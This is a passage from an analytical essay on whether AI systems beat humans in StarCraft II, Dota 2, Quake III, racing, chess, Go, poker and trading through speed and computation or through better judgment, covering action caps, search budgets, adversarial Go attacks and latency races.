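On 24 January 2019, MaNa played a live game against a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera, and won by exploiting an obvious failure to manage its units. Korzekwa considered three explanations. Controlling the camera may have been too much extra work for the program, which seemed less able to handle events on opposite sides of the map. It may have needed more than its seven days of training, since agents trained for that long had lost 94% of their games against the ones that beat MaNa earlier. Or all the versions may have had flaws that a skilled player could find within a few games, and MaNa found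 one in his sixth game.

Korzekwa favoured the first two explanations. DeepMind's internal ratings count somewhat against the first, because they put a camera agent almost level with one that had the full view. But both agents were rated against other AlphaStar agents, which may have shared their weaknesses. The third explanation is hard to dismiss, because players who met a later version online saw it wall itself into its own base and persist with failing tactics.

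### AlphaStar with a camera and a stricter cap

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of AlphaStar that played all three races, viewed the map through a camera and could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. One action could combine selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target. The game's own counter would record this as up to three actions, according to DeepMind's October 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*. The cap therefore allowed 264 actions a minute, or as many as 792 by the game's count. AlphaStar needed about 110 milliseconds to process what it saw. It also decided in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be slow to notice unexpected events.

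This version played anonymously on the game's European server and finished above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players. Its rating was 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. TLO's rating, calculated the same way from his most recent 200 games, was 6,334. The capped AlphaStar playing its best race was therefore about level with a professional whom the earlier version had beaten 5–0.

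Speed alone does not explain that difference. The earlier AlphaStar had specialised in one pairing of races on one map, and TLO was not playing his usual race. Opponents in the online games also could not study the program over repeated play, so its rating may overstate how well it would have done in a long match against a professional who could look for weaknesses.

It is also not entirely clear whether the new limits were human. With Protoss, AlphaStar averaged 187 effective actions a minute, and the human players averaged 165. Its maximum was 587 and theirs was 1,814, but a human figure that high presumably includes keys held down, as with Serral. TLO said that AlphaStar's control was excellent and precise, but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve. He was well informed, but he was not an independent judge, because he had advised DeepMind on the limits and is one of the paper's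 authors.

The better evidence of judgment comes from comparing AlphaStar with an earlier stage of its own training. When it had learned only to imitate recorded human games, it ranked above 84% of players. After 44 days of further training against other agents, it ranked above 99.8%. A faster interface cannot explain that rise, although AlphaStar's better decisions include more accurate control of units as well as better plans.

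### What changing the cap did

Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents under different action caps. They used a simplified setting with one map, Protoss on both sides and a shorter training run. They estimated each rating from 11,000 games against a set of test agents. The middle column below is calculated from the limit of 22 actions in five seconds.

| Cap relative to AlphaStar's | Program actions allowed per minute | Elo |
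|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | about 26 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 66 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 132 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 264 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 528 | 1,411 |
| No cap | unlimited | 1,392 |

Halving the cap lowered the Elo rating by a negligible 4 points. Reducing it to a quarter lowered the rating by 121 points, and reducing it to a tenth lowered it by 395. The Elo formula printed in the paper uses e where the standard formula uses 10, so a 395-point lead would mean an expected score of about 73% instead of 91%.

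On the same scale, an agent that had only imitated human games rated 936, and the game's built-in "elite" bot rated 603. The agent limited to a tenth of the usual actions still rated well above both. Training beyond imitation added about 600 points, more than the agent lost under that limit.

The drop above 100% is surprising because a player who is allowed more actions can choose not to use them. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents allowed more actions spent their training refining micro instead of learning varied strategies. If so, the cap affected what each agent learned as well as what it could do, and the ratings reflect both. The agent at half the cap may have learned better strategy to make up for its tighter limit. The uncapped agent might have overtaken the others with longer training.

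The experiment therefore shows that an agent trained for a modest action rate can play as well as one trained for twice that rate. It doesn't show how much slowing down an already trained agent would weaken it. Vinyals and colleagues tested that with the agent that only imitated people, and found that the normal cap did not weaken it. The opponents in all these tests were programs, so the results may differ somewhat against people.

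Restricting the view moderately reduced performance. Agents trained by imitation beat the elite bot in 96% of games with the full view and 87% with the camera.

### Reaction time in Dota 2

Dota 2 has two teams of five players, each controlling one hero. In June 2018, OpenAI (2018) reported that its program, OpenAI Five, took 150 to 170 actions a minute and had an average reaction time of 80 milliseconds, which is faster than a human's. It argued that such differences mattered most in one-on-one games. The next month, OpenAI increased the reaction time to 200 milliseconds and reported no evidence that the program played differently. It attributed this to the program's strength in teamwork.

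Average reaction time doesn't measure how reliably a player reacts. In an exhibition that August, one of the human players chose the hero Axe, planning to teleport next to his opponents and trap them. Irpan recounts that OpenAI Five disabled Axe every time he came into range, which made the plan useless. A person might react that fast once, but not consistently through a whole game while attending to everything else.

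The program's later record is more useful for separating reaction speed from skill. In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost both its games against top players at The International, the game's world championship. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), it kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists 12 games against strong teams from October 2018 to April 2019. OpenAI Five won all 12, and the last two were against OG, the reigning world champions.

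By then its reaction time was between 167 and 267 milliseconds, depending on when new information arrived between its observations. Berner and colleagues cite 250 milliseconds for people in controlled experiments and expect people to be slower during a game. The program's reactions had hardly changed since August, so its move from losing to winning must have come mostly from something else, most likely longer training. The opponents and some of the rules also changed, so this is not a controlled comparison. Irpan (2019) thought the program played against OG like someone with very good mechanics, and that its play no longer seemed physically impossible.

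Slowing OpenAI Five's reactions does not remove its information advantage. The program received all the visible information without having to click for it, and its five heroes ran on copies of one network with nearly identical views. Berner and colleagues did not believe that this difference in information biased the comparison significantly, but some of what looked like superb teamwork may have come from the heroes not having to tell one another what they had seen.

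The victory also came in a restricted version of the game, with 17 of its 117 heroes. OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of those games, but the program won 99.0% of the rest. Its 42 losses came against 29 teams. OG's player N0tail said after the match that his team would start winning very reliably if it could play the program 50 times. The two-game match was too short to test that prediction or to rule out weaknesses that an expert would learn to exploit.

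### Delayed agents in Quake III

DeepMind ran a more controlled test in a modified version of the first-person game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to capture each other's flag, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their base. The agents saw only the pixels of a first-person view, so they had no access to hidden game information, and they acted through a simulated gamepad.

The agents were nevertheless quicker and more accurate than people. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) found that agents responded to an opponent who had just appeared in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans. Tagging accuracy was 80% for the agents and 48% for the humans. Humans did better at long range, probably because they saw a sharper picture and had finer control. They made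 17% of their tags from beyond a certain distance, compared with 0.5% for the agents.

The researchers then reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level without retraining them. The agents won less often, but still more often than the humans. Because they had no chance to adapt to this change, this is strong evidence that they had an advantage besides accuracy.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play *Capture the Flag* while seeing everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%. The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as the humans did, but they captured and recovered more flags. Their lead therefore seems to have come more from where they went and what they did there than from winning shoot-outs.

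Testers who looked specifically for weaknesses won 30% of their games against the delayed agents. In the earlier study, two professional games testers had won 25% against undelayed agents after 12 hours of practice. If the two figures are roughly comparable, the delay made the agents only slightly easier to beat. The main limitation is the opponents' skill. The tournament's 40 participants had experience with first-person games, but beating them does not show that the agents could have beaten the world's best Quake players.

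### Racing

A race has less room for strategy, and small differences in control add up directly in the result. Sony's program Gran Turismo Sophy beat leading human drivers in the racing simulator Gran Turismo. Wurman and colleagues, in *Outracing Champion Gran Turismo Drivers with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), put its reaction time at roughly 23 to 30 milliseconds, compared with 200 to 250 for professional athletes. They retrained it with added delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, and all three versions still drove superhuman laps in time trials. Sophy also adjusted its controls only ten times a second, less often than the game allows human players to adjust theirs.

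Delayed reactions hurt a driver less in a time trial, because the corners are in the same place on every lap and a driver who knows the track can begin each action early. Racing closely against other cars could depend more on reactions, because those cars may brake or swerve without warning.

Swift, an autonomous drone from the University of Zurich, flew real races against three champion pilots and won 15 of 25. *Champion-level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kaufmann et al., 2023) reports that its delay between sensing and acting was 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. Swift left the starting podium about 120 milliseconds earlier on average, but its fastest race beat the best human time by about half a second, so a quicker start would explain only part of that margin. Low delay also helps a drone correct its course at every gate. Because Swift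 had this advantage throughout the races, the results do not show how much of its lead came from choosing a better line.

In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi. The result shows that Swift's success was not a fluke. But the drone raced at full machine speed, so the result doesn't show how much of its advantage came from acting faster rather than making better decisions.

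AI therefore kept its advantage at human reaction speed most clearly in Quake III, against strong but not elite players, and in Gran Turismo time trials, against the best human laps. OpenAI Five also beat world champions at roughly human reaction speed, though the games used a restricted set of heroes and it had a fuller view of the game than any person has. In StarCraft II, AlphaStar was still far better than most players with its action rate capped, but it did not show the lead over top professionals that it had seemed to have in January 2019.

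## In chess, Go and poker, does the machine win by computing more or by judging better?

Players take turns in chess, Go and poker, so reaction speed and click rates don't complicate the results as they did in StarCraft, but thinking time still does. A chess program may examine tens of thousands of positions before each move. Its lead over a person could come from that quantity or from how well it assesses each position. Researchers can vary the two separately because they can set how much a program searches and use a chess clock to give a human more or less time against the same program.

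### How a first impression and a search combine

Many of the strongest programs follow AlphaZero's design. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes a small version in detail. Given a position, a neural network produces a policy and a value. The policy assigns each legal move a probability, which serves as a first estimate of which moves are worth examining. The value estimates who will win. Without search, the program plays the move with the highest policy probability.

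Search tests the first impression. The usual method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of continuations one position at a time. On each pass the program starts from the current position and keeps choosing the move a with the largest

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √max(1, N(s)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here s is the position, Q(s, a) is the average value found so far after move a, and P(s, a) is the policy's probability for that move. N(s) counts earlier passes through the position, N(s, a) counts those that tried move a, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves to which the policy gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search tries them more often.

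Suppose, for illustration, that c = 1 and the program has made 100 passes. Move A has P = 0.6, 80 tries and an average value of 0.10, so it scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.17. Move B has P = 0.1, 4 tries and an average value of 0.05, so it scores 0.05 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.25. The program tries B on the next pass, even though A has the higher average value so far.

When a pass reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for every move along the path. After the last pass, the program plays the move it tried most often. In Braun's example, the network at first favors a move that wins a pawn. The search then finds a dangerous reply, the move's average falls, and later passes explore a safer alternative. The network therefore influences both which moves the program examines, through its policy, and how the program rates them, through its value estimates.

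### One network at five search budgets

Braun trained a network from random starting weights for two and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics processors, which cost $43.20 to rent. The network then played 100-game matches against the older engine Stockfish 13, restricted to a fixed number of positions per move.

| Searches per move | Elo on Braun's scale | Gain over the row above |
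|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The network is the same in every row, so the whole rise of 1,593 points comes from computation between moves. But each tenfold increase in searches adds fewer points than the one before. The first hundred searches add 798 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 99% against the version without search. The last ninety thousand add 137 points, or an expected score of about 69% against the version with 10,000 searches.

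The pattern of shrinking gains is more certain than the size of each gain. Braun tested each budget against two strengths of Stockfish and used the closer match for the rating. Against the weaker opponent alone, the four gains are 670, 495, 245 and 179, which still shrink. At the two largest budgets, the program also explored several branches at once to save time, which can make each search slightly less useful and may account for some of the flattening.

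Braun took the strength of each restricted Stockfish from a published calibration, and no person played in the matches, so these numbers are not human ratings. A rating of 1,658 doesn't mean that the network without search plays like a club player, and the table cannot show how much search the program needs to surpass a grandmaster.

Braun's smaller networks show roughly how much search a network's better judgment before searching can replace. One had 13.4 times fewer parameters than the full network and needed 100,000 searches to reach a rating of 2,873, about what the full network reached with 1,000, so the better network was worth roughly a hundredfold increase in search. Small networks also run faster, so Braun tested another one against its larger teacher with equal time. With 64 searches each, the small network trailed by 291 points. When it could make 186 searches in the time the teacher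 needed for 64, it still trailed by 166, so its extra speed made up less than half of the gap.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built a strong chess program that doesn't search. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict those estimates. During a game, the program plays the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning. The program cannot rely on memory, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

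In blitz games on the website Lichess, which last a few minutes each, this program reached a rating of 2,895 against humans but only 2,299 against other programs. Because the two pools of opponents differ, neither rating is a definitive measure of its strength. One plausible reason for the gap is that engines exploit small tactical errors that a person with only seconds to think will miss.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament among programs with and without search. It included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design.

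| Program | Policy only | Value only | 400 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

In the "value only" column, the program evaluates the position after each legal move and looks no further ahead. Search added several hundred points to both programs. But Leela's value network without search came within 52 points of AlphaZero with 400 searches, so a better network nearly made up for the lack of search. The programs also differed in their training and inputs, so this comparison is less controlled than Braun's.

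By 2026, researchers disagreed about whether to call such play "grandmaster-level". Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, used the label for Leela's network without search. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, used it for the program by Ruoss and colleagues. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, preferred "master" and thought the evidence was too weak for "grandmaster". They pointed out that the evidence from games against people consisted of online blitz and one five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. Online ratings also run well above ratings from in-person tournaments, and nobody had tested these networks in classical chess, where each player has an hour or more.

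The networks' mistakes suggest that search helps by checking moves the network already rates highly. Lin and colleagues show a position in which White can checkmate in one move, but Leela's network gives that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. A search of even one move would find the mate. Miłosz and colleagues tested the same kind of network on tactical puzzles and found that it ranked the right move second in 71% of its failures. In such cases, a little checking would be enough to find the right move.

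They also found that further training on puzzles alone gave one version the largest tactical gains in their study but lowered its playing strength by roughly 260 Elo. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor substitute for games when measuring judgment.

### Giving the human more time

Another way to vary thinking time is to change the human's clock and keep the program the same. This reveals little in ordinary games, because the best programs beat people at any time limit. A handicap makes the result uncertain again, and the Leela project has versions trained to start with pieces missing.

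Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports on a November 2025 event in which Leela started each game without a rook. Its opponents had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average rating of 2,166 from FIDE, the international chess federation, so Leela's score corresponds to a performance rating of 2,321. A player with about that rating and the same amount of time as Leela's opponents should break even against it at rook odds.

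Leela has also played rook-odds blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. It won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against opponents with an average rating of 2,714, which gives it a performance rating of 2,909.

The two performances differ by 588 points. Leela moved quickly both times, so the gap probably arose because the humans played much better with more time. Over a 60-move game, a player gets 120 minutes under the Jerusalem time control and five under the blitz one. To score evenly against Leela, a player needs a rating of about 2,900 with five minutes but only about 2,300 with two hours. According to Leela Chess Zero, Leela won in Jerusalem by keeping positions so complicated that its opponents eventually overlooked something, often a tactic that masters can usually spot given time.

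The figure of 600 is rough. The usual estimate for the difference between blitz and classical play is about 500, and the project suggests that handicap games widen it. But 12 of the 17 players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players' ratings often lag behind their strength. If the Jerusalem players were 100 points stronger than their ratings, Leela's performance rating rises to about 2,420 and the difference shrinks to about 490.

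A later series of games gives some further support. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman describes a blitz challenge in which Leela played without its queen and its opponent without a knight. Leela performed more than 100 points better when players had three minutes in total, or an equivalent limit, than when they had three minutes plus a second per move. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second per move added over a minute. Most of the slower games came later, so practice also helped the players.

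The 600-point difference implies that people gain roughly 430 points from a tenfold increase in thinking time, while Braun's program gained 137 from its last tenfold increase. The comparison is loose because the rating scales differ, but it suggests that a person playing blitz would gain much more from extra time than a program that already makes thousands of searches per move.

Even with their two hours, strong grandmasters still seem to be about a knight worse than Leela playing at blitz speed. The project estimates that a fair classical match would pit Leela without a knight against a strong grandmaster rated about 2,600, or Leela without a rook against an international master rated about 2,400. Leela's remaining lead comes from search as well as judgment. Braun's program can make 100,000 searches in an estimated five seconds or less, far more than a person could in two hours. Repeating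 the Jerusalem match with Leela's search switched off would help separate the effect of search from that of judgment.

These results also bear on the "grandmaster" dispute. In the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela's performance rating was 2,860 on Lichess's blitz scale and 2,582 on FIDE's. By that conversion, Ruoss and colleagues' network would rate around 2,600 in FIDE blitz, which is grandmaster level. But a network without search gains nothing from having more time, while its opponents gain about 500 points, so in classical chess it might only break even with players rated around 2,100. This is a crude calculation from several rating pools, and a classical match would be a much better test.

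### What people learn from the machines

If a program won only by computing more, people would struggle to find similar moves themselves. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether top players could learn something from AlphaZero that they could use without its computing power.

They compared the continuations AlphaZero preferred with ones it had considered and rejected, and looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that separated the two. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept, and kept it only if positions illustrating it improved the play of an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. The first test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

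Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, though one went only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. A person can understand and reuse that idea without examining thousands of positions, even if AlphaZero needed a search to find it.

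The experiment is small, and it counted answers as correct when they agreed with AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that seeing the solutions may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. The result suggests that some of AlphaZero's advantage is knowledge people can learn, but gives little indication of how much.

Go provides far more data. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020. For each move they calculated

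Δ = V(position after the AI's move) − V(position after the human's move),

where V is the AI's estimate of the player's chance of winning. The average human move cost about 3.5 percentage points. Professionals could study AlphaGo's moves from March 2016, but their own moves improved only after October 2017, when open-source programs began to show them the expected replies and the estimated chance of winning after each alternative. Seeing the reasons seems to have helped more than seeing the moves, although players had also had longer to absorb the new style by then.

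*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) extends the record to 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. Decision quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose after AlphaGo. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment that makes it more likely that AI caused the rise. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Some of the improvement may come from memorised openings, but players without the machine's speed clearly made better choices than before.

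Chess professionals have gained less from the latest programs than Go professionals have. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players and found mostly steady improvement over four decades, but no sign that the neural-network engines of the late 2010s had a significant effect on the best players. Perhaps chess players had already learned much of what they could from the strong conventional engines available since the 1990s, whereas Go players had no superhuman program to learn from before AlphaGo.

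Even in Go, most of the gap between people and machines remains despite what people have learned. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, at 5,185 Elo and notes that no human has exceeded 3,900. AlphaGo Zero's rating comes from games against other machines, so the exact difference means little, but people would lose practically every game against it.

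### Go positions where search is not enough

Superhuman programs can still judge some positions very badly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It steers the game towards a position in which KataGo's stones form a closed ring. KataGo wrongly treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attacking program is poor at ordinary Go, and human experts have learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help.

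The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo used no search beyond its first evaluation. When KataGo made 4,096 searches per move, the attacker still won 973 of 1,000 games while making only 600 itself. KataGo had the advantage in computation but misjudged one kind of position. Its search relied on the same network that misjudged the ring, so it repeated the mistake in most of the continuations it examined. It could discover the mistake only by searching as far as the capture.

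KataGo's developers then added examples of the attack to its training. The original attacker won 118 of 2,000 games against the retrained network without search, and none of 400 when KataGo made 600 searches per move. But after further training, the attacker beat the new network too. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested further rounds of defence. The last attacker won 56% of its games against a May 2024 version of KataGo making 65,536 searches per move.

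The attackers' win rates fell as KataGo's search budget rose, but it took a great deal of search to compensate for one gap in judgment. Even 65,536 searches did not make KataGo the favourite. The attackers had a large advantage because they could train against a fixed opponent. These results show how weak a superhuman program's judgment can be in rare positions, but they don't cast doubt on its lead over people in normal games.

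### Poker with little computing power

Poker hides some of the cards from each player and doesn't reward speed. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) introduced Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Pluribus ran on two ordinary processors, whereas AlphaGo had used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics processors against Lee Sedol. When it played copies of itself, it averaged 20 seconds per hand, about half the time professionals usually take. It therefore didn't take longer to think than professionals do, though it could calculate far more than a person in the same time.

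Before play, Pluribus practised against itself for eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. This produced a rough strategy for the whole game. Pluribus used that strategy directly in the first betting round and mostly searched for a better one in later rounds.

Chess-style search doesn't work in poker, because the value of a bet depends on what the opponents infer from it. If a player bets only with excellent cards, everyone else will fold. Pluribus therefore calculated what it would do with every hand it could be holding, made that plan hard for opponents to read, and then acted on its real cards. It also considered four ways each player might continue, to allow for opponents changing their style later in the hand.

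Over 12 days and 10,000 hands, Pluribus played five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than a million dollars. It won an average of 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes), a very high rate against such opponents. The standard error was 2.5 big blinds even after a statistical correction for luck, so Pluribus was probably better than the professionals, but by an uncertain margin. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 3.2 big blinds per hundred hands, with a standard error of 1.5.

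Pluribus is good evidence that a machine can win at poker without acting faster, acting more often or using an unusually large computer. It is weaker evidence that a machine can win by judgment without calculation, because Pluribus plans for every possible hand at the table, which no professional can do.

### Is search bandwidth or judgment?

There is a good case for counting search as bandwidth. Without its search budget, Braun's network drops from 3,251 to 1,658, although the network itself is unchanged, and faster hardware would let it search more in the same time. Humans also play several hundred points better in classical games than in blitz, and we wouldn't attribute that gain to better judgment. On this view, much of the machine's lead in chess comes from speed in calculating moves rather than in playing them.

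But a better move found by searching counts as better judgment under the definition used so far, because both players see the same board, make one move and have the same time limit. Search also depends on the quality of the network that guides it. Braun's small network needed about a hundred times as many searches to match the full network, and KataGo lost to an opponent that searched less.

Training also moves the boundary between bandwidth and judgment. Braun's network learned from an estimated 100 billion searches, and Ruoss and colleagues used the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish's computation to train a network that chooses moves without searching. If search counts as bandwidth, it is odd that the same computation counts as judgment once a network has learned to predict its results. Similarly, a grandmaster's quick intuition comes partly from years of slow analysis.

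Both answers are defensible, and the choice matters less if a comparison reports the search budget and the strength without search alongside the final result. For other fields, it seems more useful to ask what search needs to work. A chess program has the exact rules, so it can simulate a move and the replies to it before playing it. Pluribus had no access to its opponents' cards, but it also had the exact rules and could practise on simulated hands. A planner choosing a site for a hospital has no exact model of how patients, staff and politicians will respond. A faster computer can work through more scenarios, but if the model is wrong about something important, most of them will contain the same error, much as KataGo's did.

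## In trading, do machines profit from being first, from covering more, or from forecasting better?

Unlike chess, trading has no exact rules for a program to search, but its results can be measured in money. A program can profit by reaching an offer before its rivals, by collecting small gains from thousands of securities that no person could follow at once, or by predicting prices better than people with the same information. The first two advantages are execution bandwidth and the third is judgment. Trading firms rarely disclose how much they earn from each, so the evidence comes mostly from exchange records, simulations and public contests.

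### Being first

A latency race is a contest to react first to public information. Suppose a share trades on two exchanges, and a market maker (a firm that continually quotes prices to buy and to sell) is offering to sell it at £10.00 on the second.

1. A large purchase on the first exchange pushes the price there up to £10.02.
2. The market maker's offer is now stale, because it no longer reflects what the share is worth.
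3. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, while other firms send orders to buy at £10.00.
4. The second exchange processes these messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buyer's order comes first, the buyer gains about 2p a share at the market maker's expense.
5. The firms that came too late receive a message that their attempts failed.

Better judgment would not have helped the firms that lost these races. If ten firms are equally fast and one of them is the market maker, its cancellation arrives first only about a tenth of the time. Market makers recover the resulting losses by widening the spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices, so other investors pay for the races.

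Ordinary market data omit failed messages, so they don't show which traders lost a race. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) instead used complete message data from the London Stock Exchange, examining about 2.2 billion messages concerning the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel the same offer at almost the same time and some of them failed.

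The winner most commonly beat the next participant by 5 to 10 microseconds. A human reaction takes at least 20,000 times as long. The margins were so small that in about 4% of races the winning message reached the exchange after the first losing one but was processed first because of random delays in the exchange's computers.

The average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day, roughly one a minute, and races made up 22% of trading volume. Each was worth about £2 on average. Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses, so the races were mainly among a few very fast machines. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost at 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value of trading outside races. They estimated that about $5 billion a year was at stake when extrapolated to the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, excluding futures, bonds, currencies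 and options.

The London data are more than ten years old, but races on this timescale probably continue. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) finds orders for Chicago futures arriving within microseconds of one another and treats races as the leading explanation. The public data from Chicago don't include failed attempts, so they aren't enough to confirm or rule out that explanation.

Speed also explains much of the difference in performance among fast firms. In *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, Baron, Brogaard and colleagues found that firms performed better after they moved up the speed ranking by upgrading their colocation (placing their computers next to the exchange's). This comes close to changing bandwidth while holding judgment fixed, because most of a firm's people and methods presumably stay the same. However, firms choose when to upgrade and may improve other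 things at the same time. Speed helped them manage risk as well as exploit short-lived information. An earlier abstract of the paper adds that new entrants were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave the business.

The profit from speed depends on how fast a firm is relative to its rivals. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes this competition as a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm has to invest in speed to avoid losing to the others, but when they all do, they pay for the equipment without gaining an advantage.

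### Removing the speed advantage

Exchanges can remove the advantage of being a few microseconds faster by running frequent batch auctions, which collect orders over a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and execute them together at a single price. A firm gains nothing by arriving first within the interval. Firms that want the same stale offer have to bid against one another, which pushes the price towards £10.02.

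A speed bump slightly delays incoming messages. To protect market makers in a race, it has to delay their cancellations less than it delays the orders that would take their offers. Delaying every message equally would not change which arrives first.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would reduce the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%. This is the 0.53 basis points divided by an average spread of just over 3. The figure is a prediction from a market that still had races, not the measured result of a reform. Exchanges in Chicago and London, among others, had proposed speed bumps by 2019, but Aquilina and colleagues found no broad consensus among regulators on whether to intervene.

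A batch auction in effect throttles the whole market. It would eliminate the profit from races but hardly affect a trader with a better forecast of next month's prices. The $5 billion is therefore a rough estimate of how much stock-market profit depends on reacting a few microseconds sooner.

### Covering more

Profits from pure speed are small but fairly reliable. Dark pools, which are private trading venues, often take their prices from a public exchange, and those prices can be briefly out of date. According to *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026), high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96% to 99% of dark-pool trades at such stale prices. Forecasting is much less certain. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, as saying, "We're right 50.75 percent of the time". A firm has to make a great many bets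 for an edge that small to be useful.

The investment researcher Richard Grinold gave a formula for this in 1989:

information ratio = information coefficient × √(number of independent bets).

The information ratio is a portfolio's average return above a benchmark, divided by the standard deviation of that extra return. Both are usually annual figures, so the formula uses the number of bets per year. The information coefficient (IC) is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect foresight.

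To derive the formula, let s be the forecast for one bet and r the outcome, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the trader stakes an amount proportional to s, betting on a fall when s is negative. The profit on the bet is then s × r. Its average is the correlation between s and r, which is the IC, and its standard deviation is close to 1 when the IC is small. Over N independent bets the average profits add up to N × IC. The standard deviation grows only to √N, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. The information ratio is therefore

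(N × IC) / √N = IC × √N.

Suppose a machine has an IC of 0.02 and makes 10,000 bets a year, while a human expert has an IC of 0.10 and makes 100.

| | 100 bets | 10,000 bets |
|---|---|---|
| Human skill (IC 0.10) | 1 | 10 |
| Machine skill (IC 0.02) | 0.2 | 2 |

An ordinary comparison shows only the expert's ratio of 1 and the machine's ratio of 2, so the machine looks twice as good even though its forecasts are only a fifth as good. Its hundredfold lead in coverage multiplies its ratio by ten, which more than makes up for its weaker forecasts. Because the formula is a product, the contributions of coverage and skill, measured as ratios, are the same whichever is changed first, unlike in the auditing example.

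The same calculation applies to Mercer's figure of being right 50.75% of the time. If all stakes are equal, the average gain is 0.5075 − 0.4925 = 0.015 per unit staked. After 100 independent bets the trader has about a 56% chance of being ahead, and after 10,000 bets about 93%.

### When the bets are not independent

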